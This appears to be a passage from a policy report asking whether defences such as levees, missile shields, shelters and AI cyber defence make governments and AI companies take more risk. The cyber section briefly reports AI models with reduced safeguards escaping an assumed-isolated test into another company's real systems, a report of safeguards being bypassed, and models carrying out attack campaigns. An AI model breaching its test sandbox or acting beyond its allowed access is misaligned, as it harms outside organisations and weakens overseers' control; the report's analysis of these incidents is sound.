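The levees may still have done more good than harm. Suppose a floodplain has 1,000 homes and would gain 20 a year without a levee but 30 a year with one. After 20 years, it would have 1,400 homes without the levee and 1,600 with it. If the levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 1%, the average number of homes flooded each year falls from 28 to 16. Without the extra building, it would have fallen to 14, so the new homes cancel a seventh of the benefit. The extra building may also be sensible, because the land is safer. But a flood that overwhelms the levee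 will now hit 1,600 homes instead of 1,400.

Defences against AI-enabled attacks could have a similar effect. A country might deploy AI much more widely because it could cope with ordinary hacking and outbreaks. Its average losses could fall for years, while the wider deployment increased the damage from a rare event that its defences could not stop, such as losing control of a very capable system.

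Levees can also move the danger elsewhere. Bradt and Aldy (2023) estimate that levees raise the value of the homes they protect by 3% but reduce the value of nearby homes by 1%, because those homes become more likely to flood. Neighbours may then want higher levees too. *Flood Your Neighbors*, which tests for such competition along the upper Mississippi, reports in preliminary results that counties hit by the 1993 flood built their levees higher. Air filters and vaccines don't have this problem, since stopping a disease in one country makes it less likely to reach the next. Cyber defence could be more like levees if attackers who cannot get into a bank try a hospital instead.

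People also respond to who pays for the damage. The American government has withdrawn support for development along some risky stretches of coast. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* cites an earlier study that found over 75% less development there than in neighbouring areas. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because officials may have chosen stretches that already had little development. Still, this is evidence of moral hazard rather than risk compensation, because federal money doesn't change how dangerous the storms are.

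None of these studies shows how governments behave. A closer parallel would be governments becoming less willing to cut emissions because geoengineering might cool the planet, but Reynolds judged the general evidence on that concern inconclusive.

### War games

War games put people in the position of governments and AI companies. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, two teams usually play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides up its AI research and chooses up to two other actions, such as regulating, recruiting scientists or spying. Teams can keep their choices secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

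In the games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Spying and hacking were widespread, and a team's success with secret research often depended on keeping hackers out. Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. When one side seemed to be winning, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI.

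Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not test the effect of better defences, because the core rules stayed much the same throughout. A test of this would give some groups strong civil defences and others weak ones, then compare how fast they developed AI. No such comparison seems to have been published. RAND has run exercises on the necessary scale. Girven reports that it ran 52 sessions, using nine crisis scenarios, in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a version in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the participants through an AI crisis. Varying the strength of the country's defences between sessions would be a small change.

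The facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees as often necessary for the best outcomes. This supports the idea that making defeat less frightening helps rivals cooperate, although the protection came from a promise and not from defences. The facilitators also noticed that governments that took strong action on AI safety early in a game sometimes turned to other goals later, which resembles the complacency that critics of resilience expect.

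This evidence is weak, however. The three facilitators who supplied the observations had also helped design the game, ruled on what happened in it and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so, and they may have acted out the race they already expected.

### From drivers to governments

Of this evidence, only Peltzman's disputed result shows people taking enough extra risk to cancel all the safety they gained. None of it shows anything like the reversal possible in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where limiting the damage from a disaster can more than triple the expected harm. But there are reasons to expect governments and AI companies to respond more strongly to protection than drivers do.

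One factor is how much people gain by taking more risk. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt saves a few minutes, whereas a landowner who builds behind a levee has a house to sell. This may be why levees changed behaviour so much more than seat belts did. An AI company that cuts its testing to release a model sooner, or a government that lets it, is in a position more like the landowner's.

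An average response close to zero is also much less reassuring for AI than for road safety, because an AI race has far fewer actors. There are millions of drivers, so a few who become reckless barely affect the number of deaths. In a race between two countries, one government becoming bolder can make both speed up.

Governments will also find it harder to judge how well protected they are. Road deaths happen every day, so researchers can measure what a seat belt does, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Suppose a government believes its defences would halve the damage from a disaster, so it accepts twice the chance of one. The expected harm stays the same if the government is right, but rises by 60% if the defences would cut the damage by only a fifth.

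Finally, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision. The seat-belt evidence is mildly encouraging, since drivers who felt safer do not seem to have put pedestrians in much more danger. But drivers can see the people they endanger and may face prison for hitting them. A government that has protected its own hospitals and power stations has less reason to worry about an accident that would mostly hurt countries without such defences, and no court can reliably make it pay for the damage.

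## What happened when rival states built defences

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was surrounding Moscow with radars and nuclear-armed rockets meant to destroy incoming missiles. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, wrote in May 1966 that a very small number of American missiles could probably overwhelm the system if they used decoys and chaff, which confuses radar. In fact it could have coped with only six or seven missiles. Yet by early 1968 the United States was aiming more than 100 of its long-range Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the force, at Soviet anti-missile sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). In 1991 American war plans still assigned 69 warheads to a single radar near Moscow.

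So American planners aimed a hundred missiles at a shield that could stop only a handful. They knew about decoys but did not trust them enough to assign the Minuteman missiles to other targets. They allowed for the possibility that the shield might work better than they expected.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought the Soviet Union would react to an American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shield in much the same way. In his speech on the "action-reaction phenomenon", included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that if the United States built a heavy shield across the whole country, the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel it out. He had told colleagues that the Soviets would want to regain the ability to kill about 80 million Americans, and that the contest would cost each side $30–40 billion over two decades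 and leave neither better off.

In the same speech, McNamara announced a much smaller missile defence, mainly against China. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimated that a limited system would cost about $4 billion and might keep American deaths from an attack by 75 Chinese missiles below two million.

### Did shields cause the spread of multiple warheads?

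A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. This is a cheap way to counter missile defences, because the defender has more warheads to shoot down. The United States deployed the Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, with up to 14, in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in 1975. The 550 Minuteman IIIs alone could carry 1,650 warheads, and each superpower's arsenal eventually passed 10,000 warheads.

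The early timing suggests that fear of Soviet defences played a part. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that American work on decoys and similar devices sped up in 1961, as intelligence agencies raised their estimates of what Soviet defences could do. Melvin Laird, who was defence secretary when the first MIRVs entered service, later called them a hedge against those defences.

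But MIRVs had other attractions. An official history from 1976, which the Pentagon released to the National Security Archive with heavy cuts, lists a stronger first-strike capability among their expected benefits. Daniel Buchonnet, who wrote the history, conceded that MIRVs "probably contributed to an escalation of the arms race", because the Soviets could see them as a way to destroy Soviet missiles on the ground.

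The best evidence against blaming missile defences for the spread of MIRVs is that MIRVs kept multiplying after a treaty all but abolished those defences in 1972. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon says the race "didn't skip a beat". He attributes this mainly to the Soviet Union adding 200–300 new missiles a year and the United States wanting to be able to destroy those missiles in their silos.

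According to a chapter published by the Stimson Center, presidents wanted more accurate and more numerous warheads because they thought allies and enemies were watching the nuclear balance. The chapter finds that others have much overstated the role of the air force and its supporters in Congress. The air force had wanted more Minuteman missiles, and turned to MIRVs only after losing that argument. Arms control may also have helped MIRVs spread, since the 1972 limits on offensive weapons restricted launchers but not MIRVs.

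The Moscow shield probably helped start MIRV development but can't explain how many MIRVs the superpowers built. This is a discouraging precedent for AI. A country might develop a more capable model to get through a rival's cyber defences, then find so many other uses for it that it would keep advancing its models even if those defences disappeared.

Fear of new offensive weapons also drove plans for defences. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that the Nixon administration justified Safeguard, its proposed missile defence system, as the answer to multiple warheads it thought the Soviets were developing.

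### Why both sides gave up their shields

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territory against missiles. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow, and the Americans kept theirs around a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, until Congress closed the site soon afterwards.

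The official reasoning, set out in the treaty's preamble, was that limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive arms. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made the same case to Congress in June 1972. If both countries built nationwide shields, each would want more warheads to get through the other's shield, and then more interceptors to stop the other's extra warheads.

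Kissinger had earlier advised Nixon, in May 1969, that a ban on missile defences was probably not in America's interest (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). He argued that a ban would make the Soviets better able to retaliate after an American first strike, and he doubted that a president who expected worse retaliation would be as resolute in a crisis.

Money and technology probably changed American policy as much as theory did. Safeguard survived a tied Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president voted for it, and Congress never paid for the whole system. The Soviets had scaled back their plans for Moscow, and the CIA thought they probably did so because they realised a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the defences. In 1970 the Nixon administration proposed limiting defences to the two capitals. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets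 to refuse, but they liked the idea. According to the National Security Archive, they had decided that a race in defences was not in their interest.

Both countries therefore gave up expensive defences that they doubted would work. Persuading a government to give up a cheap, effective defence would be much harder.

The treaty stopped the competition in missile defences for about 30 years. Its effect on offensive weapons is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many warheads the superpowers would have built if each had faced thousands of interceptors. The treaty seems to have removed one of several reasons to build more.

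### Missiles, cities and data centres

During the Cold War, many strategists thought that protecting weapons was stabilising but protecting people was destabilising. If both sides can still retaliate after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to launch in a hurry because of a warning that may be false. Submarines and concrete silos protect weapons in this way, and interceptors can too. McNamara estimated that a limited shield might save 200–300 Minuteman missiles from a heavy Soviet attack.

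Even a poor shield over cities can have the opposite effect. Suppose a country can intercept 100 warheads and its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 900 get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 warheads, it can stop the remaining 100. The rival therefore has a reason to build more weapons or to launch early in a crisis.

In practice, it was hard to distinguish defences for missiles from defences for people, because the same radars and interceptors could protect a silo or the town beside it. The treaty therefore limited them at silos as well. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites meant to protect American missiles.

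Hardened data centres, which Mazarr recommends, make a preventive attack less tempting, as missile silos do. But unlike a silo, which only protects a missile that has already been built, a data centre that survives an attack can go on training AI.

Defences that protect hospitals, power grids and populations resemble a shield over cities, but they are less threatening because vaccines and software patches don't stop nuclear warheads. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI won't provide a perfect defence against warheads either. China could therefore still launch a nuclear retaliation against an America with excellent biological and cyber defences.

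The exception is a rival that relies on the threat the defences remove. If China hoped that threatening the American power grid would deter the United States from defending Taiwan, hardening the grid would weaken that threat, and China might look for another. No government can publicly object to vaccines on these grounds, because biological weapons are illegal and no state admits to relying on them.

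### After the American withdrawal

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed defences against countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia announced it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. President Putin later said the American withdrawal had left Russia no choice but to improve its offensive missiles. In 2018 he presented several new weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as ways to defeat American defences.

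Those defences were still small, and the reaction, as in the 1960s, was to what they might become. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the United States installed its 44th long-range interceptor in November 2017, when Russia had well over 1,000 deployed warheads.

But the number of warheads didn't rise. In May 2002, with the withdrawal already under way, the two countries agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and in 2010 they agreed on 1,550. The end of the treaty didn't prevent large reductions, perhaps because both arsenals were far bigger than either country needed. Russia responded by developing new kinds of weapon. It might have built some of these anyway, since they also brought Putin prestige and kept weapons designers in work.

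The Pentagon's estimates of China's nuclear arsenal rose from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Chinese strategists have long worried that American missile defences could intercept a small retaliatory strike. Accurate American conventional missiles, tension over Taiwan and a desire for great-power status could each also explain the increase. The most rapid growth came nearly two decades after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

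### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The shield, later named Golden Dome, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning.

In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, gave the first public details of how it would work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against smaller countries and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, with newer technology, is due in 2035. By August, twelve contractors had passed ground tests of parts for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

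Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with some 60% of that going on the space-based layer. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* describes this layer as 7,800 interceptors that could engage only ten targets at once. The layer would therefore cost roughly $72 billion for each missile it could engage in a simultaneous launch, far more than Russia or China would spend to add an eleventh.

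Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) reach a similar conclusion with their own model in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. They find that both countries could easily develop effective countermeasures, and they expect the interceptors to provoke destabilising responses. Guetlein told Congress in April that the space-based interceptors might be too expensive, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026).

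Golden Dome already has funding problems. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators rejected the way the Pentagon wanted to fund the next year's work. They offered about $9.8 billion instead of the $17.5 billion the Pentagon had requested, and demanded an independent cost estimate.

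China and Russia objected to Golden Dome long before any of it was in orbit. The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes the danger as a first strike followed by a shield against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike", the same scenario as in the numerical example above. A year later, Xi Jinping and Putin called the project "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*.

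The Pentagon's refusal to brief the CBO on its plans can't have helped. If Congress's own analysts couldn't find out what the shield was supposed to stop, Beijing had little reason to assume the best. Still, both countries were modernising their forces before Trump's order, and governments can protest without changing what they build. It is too early to tell which weapons, if any, they will build because of Golden Dome.

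### Shelters

Civil defence is closer to what people usually mean by societal resilience than missile defence is. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million, mostly to find and stock shelters against radioactive fallout. Surveyors soon identified space for more than 100 million people, largely in existing buildings. But Congress was unwilling to pay for a big programme of new shelters, and public interest faded.

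The Soviet Union did more. In 1978 the CIA estimated that the Soviets had over 100,000 full-time civil defence staff, shelters for about 110,000 leaders, and blast shelters for 10–20% of people in cities. Most other city residents would have had to leave on foot or by whatever transport was available.

Americans disagreed about what this meant. Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, argued in 1976 that Soviet civil defence could help Moscow come out ahead in a nuclear war, and so coerce the United States without fighting one. The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident in their shelters, and that the programme was unlikely to embolden them to risk a nuclear attack.

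Soviet preparations led to some imitation in the United States. In 1978 President Carter signed a directive that called for better civil defence, partly to influence how others perceived the balance between the superpowers. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years, mainly on plans to evacuate cities. Congress refused most of the money, and many towns refused to take part.

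There is little sign that either side's shelters led the other to build more missiles or to act more cautiously. The obvious explanation is that an attacker could already destroy far more than shelters could protect, so it had no need to respond. This is weak evidence that civil defences are harmless, because much better ones might have caused more alarm.

Switzerland built much better shelters. A 1963 law led to shelter places for virtually the whole population, and nobody seems to have taken this as a sign that the Swiss were planning an attack. They had no nuclear weapons to launch while their population sheltered. How threatening a shelter looks depends on what else its owner has. This is a problem for the United States and China, since both are building powerful AI along with their defences.

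### Biodefence and suspicion

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but allows work on protection against them, and it does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

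Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, American restraint failed to reassure them because they could not see it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, toured former American weapons sites in 1991 and later said he had realised that the Americans had no programme left. But suspicion may not have been the main cause of the Soviet programme. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering, which their country had neglected, and had told the leadership that the technology could produce new weapons. Secrecy then protected the programme from anyone who might have objected. It shrank only after defectors had exposed it and the Soviet state had collapsed.

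American defences came under suspicion later. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to several billion. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

Most of the controversy that followed was about research into what an attacker might do, rather than vaccines and stockpiles. Just before the anthrax letters, the *New York Times* had revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat existing vaccines. Officials said they had to understand such threats to defend against them. Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel replied in 2004 that some of the work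 planned for a new laboratory in Maryland would come close to developing weapons, or amount to it. They had reason to worry about how such work would look to other states, since the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement in July 2001 and would surely have suspected any rival that was secretly testing germ bombs.

Russia has since accused the United States of supporting biological weapons laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine. When it asked the UN Security Council to investigate the laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, only China voted with it. In a 2025 joint statement, Russia and China demanded an end to American "military biological activities", but they also called for a verification system that would make such accusations easier to test.

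Some of the suspicion may be sincere, but the accusations are also useful propaganda during a war. The American government believes that Russia still has an offensive programme. If so, American biodefence need not be the cause, since the Soviet programme grew when the United States was doing far less. The clearest lesson is that some defensive activities look worse than others. For example, a rival may worry much less about an AI system that designs vaccines than about tests of whether the same system can design a virus to evade those vaccines.

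### How far the comparison with AI goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the nuclear precedent can still show what won't work for AI.

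Limits on AI would be harder to verify than the limits on missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each side could check the other's compliance with its own satellites, because missile defence radars are enormous and take years to build, and the treaty forbade deliberate concealment. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show whether the computers inside are being used to find software flaws in order to fix them or to exploit them.

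Partial protection is also more useful against most AI-enabled attacks than it was against nuclear ones. If a shield stops half of 1,000 warheads, the other 500 still leave the country in ruins, but stopping half of the cyberattacks on a country's hospitals saves many patients, and the attacker may decide that the rest aren't worth the risk of retaliation. Cyber defences also face real attacks every day, so rivals can learn how good they are. Nobody ever fired a nuclear missile at Moscow's shield, so American planners could assume it was highly effective.

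The most awkward difference for the hopeful argument is that the Cold War offers no example of two great powers slowing down because their people were safe, which is what advocates of resilience want rivals to do. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. The 1972 treaty kept them vulnerable, with each government confident that its missiles would survive an attack and its cities would not.

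## Cyber defence in use: does it shrink the leader's advantage or raise demand for frontier models?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave selected defenders models that are unusually good at finding software flaws, but did not release those models to the public. The results so far help show whether defending with these models makes a rival's lead less frightening or mainly makes defenders want the next model sooner.

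### From flaw to installed patch

AI cyber defence starts with a search for flaws, which are mistakes in code that an attacker could use. One method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. In another, a language model reads the code and points out suspicious places. The system then tries to prove that a suspected flaw is real by building an input that triggers it. Next it writes a patch, a change to the code meant to fix the flaw, and checks that the input no longer does harm and that the program still works. The software's maintainers review the patch and release it. Users then have to install the new version.

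The largest public test of the early steps was the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of credit for language models. Between them, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. At the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

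The contest left out the slowest steps, since no team had to persuade a busy maintainer to accept a patch or a hospital to install it. The organisers had also written most of the flaws. Outside a contest, finding a flaw takes minutes to days, but developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*. Installation can take longer still. Cybersecurity Dive reports that critical infrastructure operators often have customised equipment on which patches are hard to test, if the equipment can be patched at all.

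### Many flaws found, far fewer fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release to the public. Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners could use it to search their own software and the open-source software (code that anyone can inspect and reuse) on which much of the internet runs. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

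By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious. Fixing them has gone much more slowly, at least in open-source software, where Anthropic publishes running totals.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Flaws reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Flaws patched by maintainers** | 97 | 629 |
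| **Patches installed by users** | Unknown | Unknown |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for reports and patches, and the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures. The possible flaws include false alarms, although outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 they had checked by November.

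The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November, from 6% to 12%. But maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and released only about 530 more patches, so the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The situation is probably somewhat better than that, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, several maintainers had told Anthropic by May that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

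Companies fix their own code faster than open-source maintainers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), a similar programme for defenders, includes a tool that had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code by June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, though many of these may have been minor. OpenAI's results with open-source maintainers look more like Anthropic's. OpenAI lists 858 issues found, 263 patches written and 143 accepted.

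Some outsiders doubt that Mythos is special. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in Anthropic's public records before Anthropic reported them. It also noted that the firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

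Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. It claims an advantage mainly in finding the subtlest ones and turning them into working attacks. That claim has some independent support, since Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. So a defender can find many flaws with publicly available models, but may need a frontier model to find the last few.

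### How fast attackers move

Publishing a flaw warns attackers as well as users. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers took about two months on average to exploit a newly published flaw in 2018–19, but five days by 2023. These averages cover flaws that attackers went on to exploit widely, so they exaggerate the danger from a typical one. But an organisation that installs updates every three months waits 45 days on average for a fix, which would leave it open to attack through such a flaw for about 40 days.

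Finding more flaws can make organisations that are slow to install updates less safe for a while, because each flaw needs an update. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though part of the increase may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws.

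Once inside a network, an intruder has to spread from one machine to the next. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American test in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models finished the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, finished it once. In an earlier British test, a full attempt cost about £65. However, the simulated company had weak defences, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect.

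Real attackers have had less success so far. In 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had one of Anthropic's models do an estimated 80–90% of the detailed work, but broke into only a few targets. The model sometimes invented results, so people had to check them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, AI-run campaigns have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems.

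Developers have also broken into other organisations by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test, had reached the real systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Meta reported in August that one of its models had also hacked another company. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular claim that these models had "gone rogue". In OpenAI's case they blame the people who removed the safeguards without properly isolating the test.

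Better isolation doesn't require a better model, so these accidents are no reason to speed up. But they could worry a rival. If China found an American lab's model inside one of its power companies, it might not believe the intrusion was an accident, even if the lab had built the model for defence.

### Does a head start reward speed?

Google followed Anthropic and OpenAI in July. Popa and Flynn (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that governments and trusted partners will get Google's new security model first, to give them a "head start" in fixing flaws. That head start lasts only until attackers have an equally good model. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it called these cyber capabilities "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead" in AI, as critics of the hopeful argument would expect.

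Suppose defenders get a new model in January and attackers get an equally good one in July. Finishing the defenders' model two months earlier would lengthen their head start from six months to eight, but only if the attackers' model still arrived in July. If rival developers responded by also finishing two months earlier, the head start would return to six months and everyone would be developing AI faster.

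A lead over other American developers has been short. On 22 June, 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. But OpenAI also restricted its model to approved defenders, so attackers did not gain the same capability that day. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind. In a test on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average.

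A three-month head start is long enough to patch a typical flaw but far too short to clear the backlog. Between May and November, maintainers patched about three a day of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch those still open in November. A model that was better only at finding flaws would lengthen the backlog. Defenders might gain more if AI developers paid maintainers, or used the models they already have to write and test patches.

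Developers can also give defenders a longer head start over attackers without speeding up development, by waiting longer before they release a model to everyone. This fails if a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime, so developers would need to agree on the delay or have governments impose it. Giving defenders access first could therefore become a reason to coordinate.

There is still a case for staying at the frontier. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. Software that an older model has checked thoroughly may still be vulnerable to a newer one, so governments aware of this will be reluctant to let a rival have the newer model first.

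Defence also brings in customers. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks and others, some of whom may go on to pay. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* points out that OpenAI expanded its programme in June, while Anthropic's two best models were offline. Having the newest model with the highest score is an obvious selling point to a company choosing between suppliers, even if a cheaper model would have found most of the same flaws.

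### When another country controls the model

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

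The government soon relaxed the restrictions. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski still described Mythos as available only to approved American institutions and the exempted partners. On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. This widens access in practice, but the government may still require a licence.

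The withdrawal showed allies who used these models to protect their networks that the American government could take a defence away within days. The French president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny others GPS in a crisis, Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

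Frontier models are harder to copy than navigation satellites because the standard to match keeps rising. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of electricity, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other country is on a credible path to building frontier models independently.

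They advise other countries to buy enough computing power to run downloadable models domestically, and to use more than one supplier. They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, as energy importers do. OpenAI has already made access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If countries follow this advice, the directive will increase demand for chips and downloadable models, but it won't add another country to the race at the frontier.

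It could still affect the race between the United States and China. Chinese companies now lead in downloadable models, so an American ally that wants protection from decisions in Washington may come to rely on Chinese software. American officials could then treat China's progress as a greater threat. But there is no good evidence yet that the directive has changed what other governments spend. The United Arab Emirates began its heavy investment in AI in 2024, and Britain published its plan to expand public computing power in January 2025, so neither was a response to the events of June 2026.

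### Defences that don't need the newest model

A patch protects everyone who installs it, whichever model found the flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that had been found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five of the six entries that planned to attack Firefox then withdrew, presumably because they had relied on the same flaw. Similarly, one public patch can stop both American and Chinese intelligence agencies from exploiting a secret flaw.

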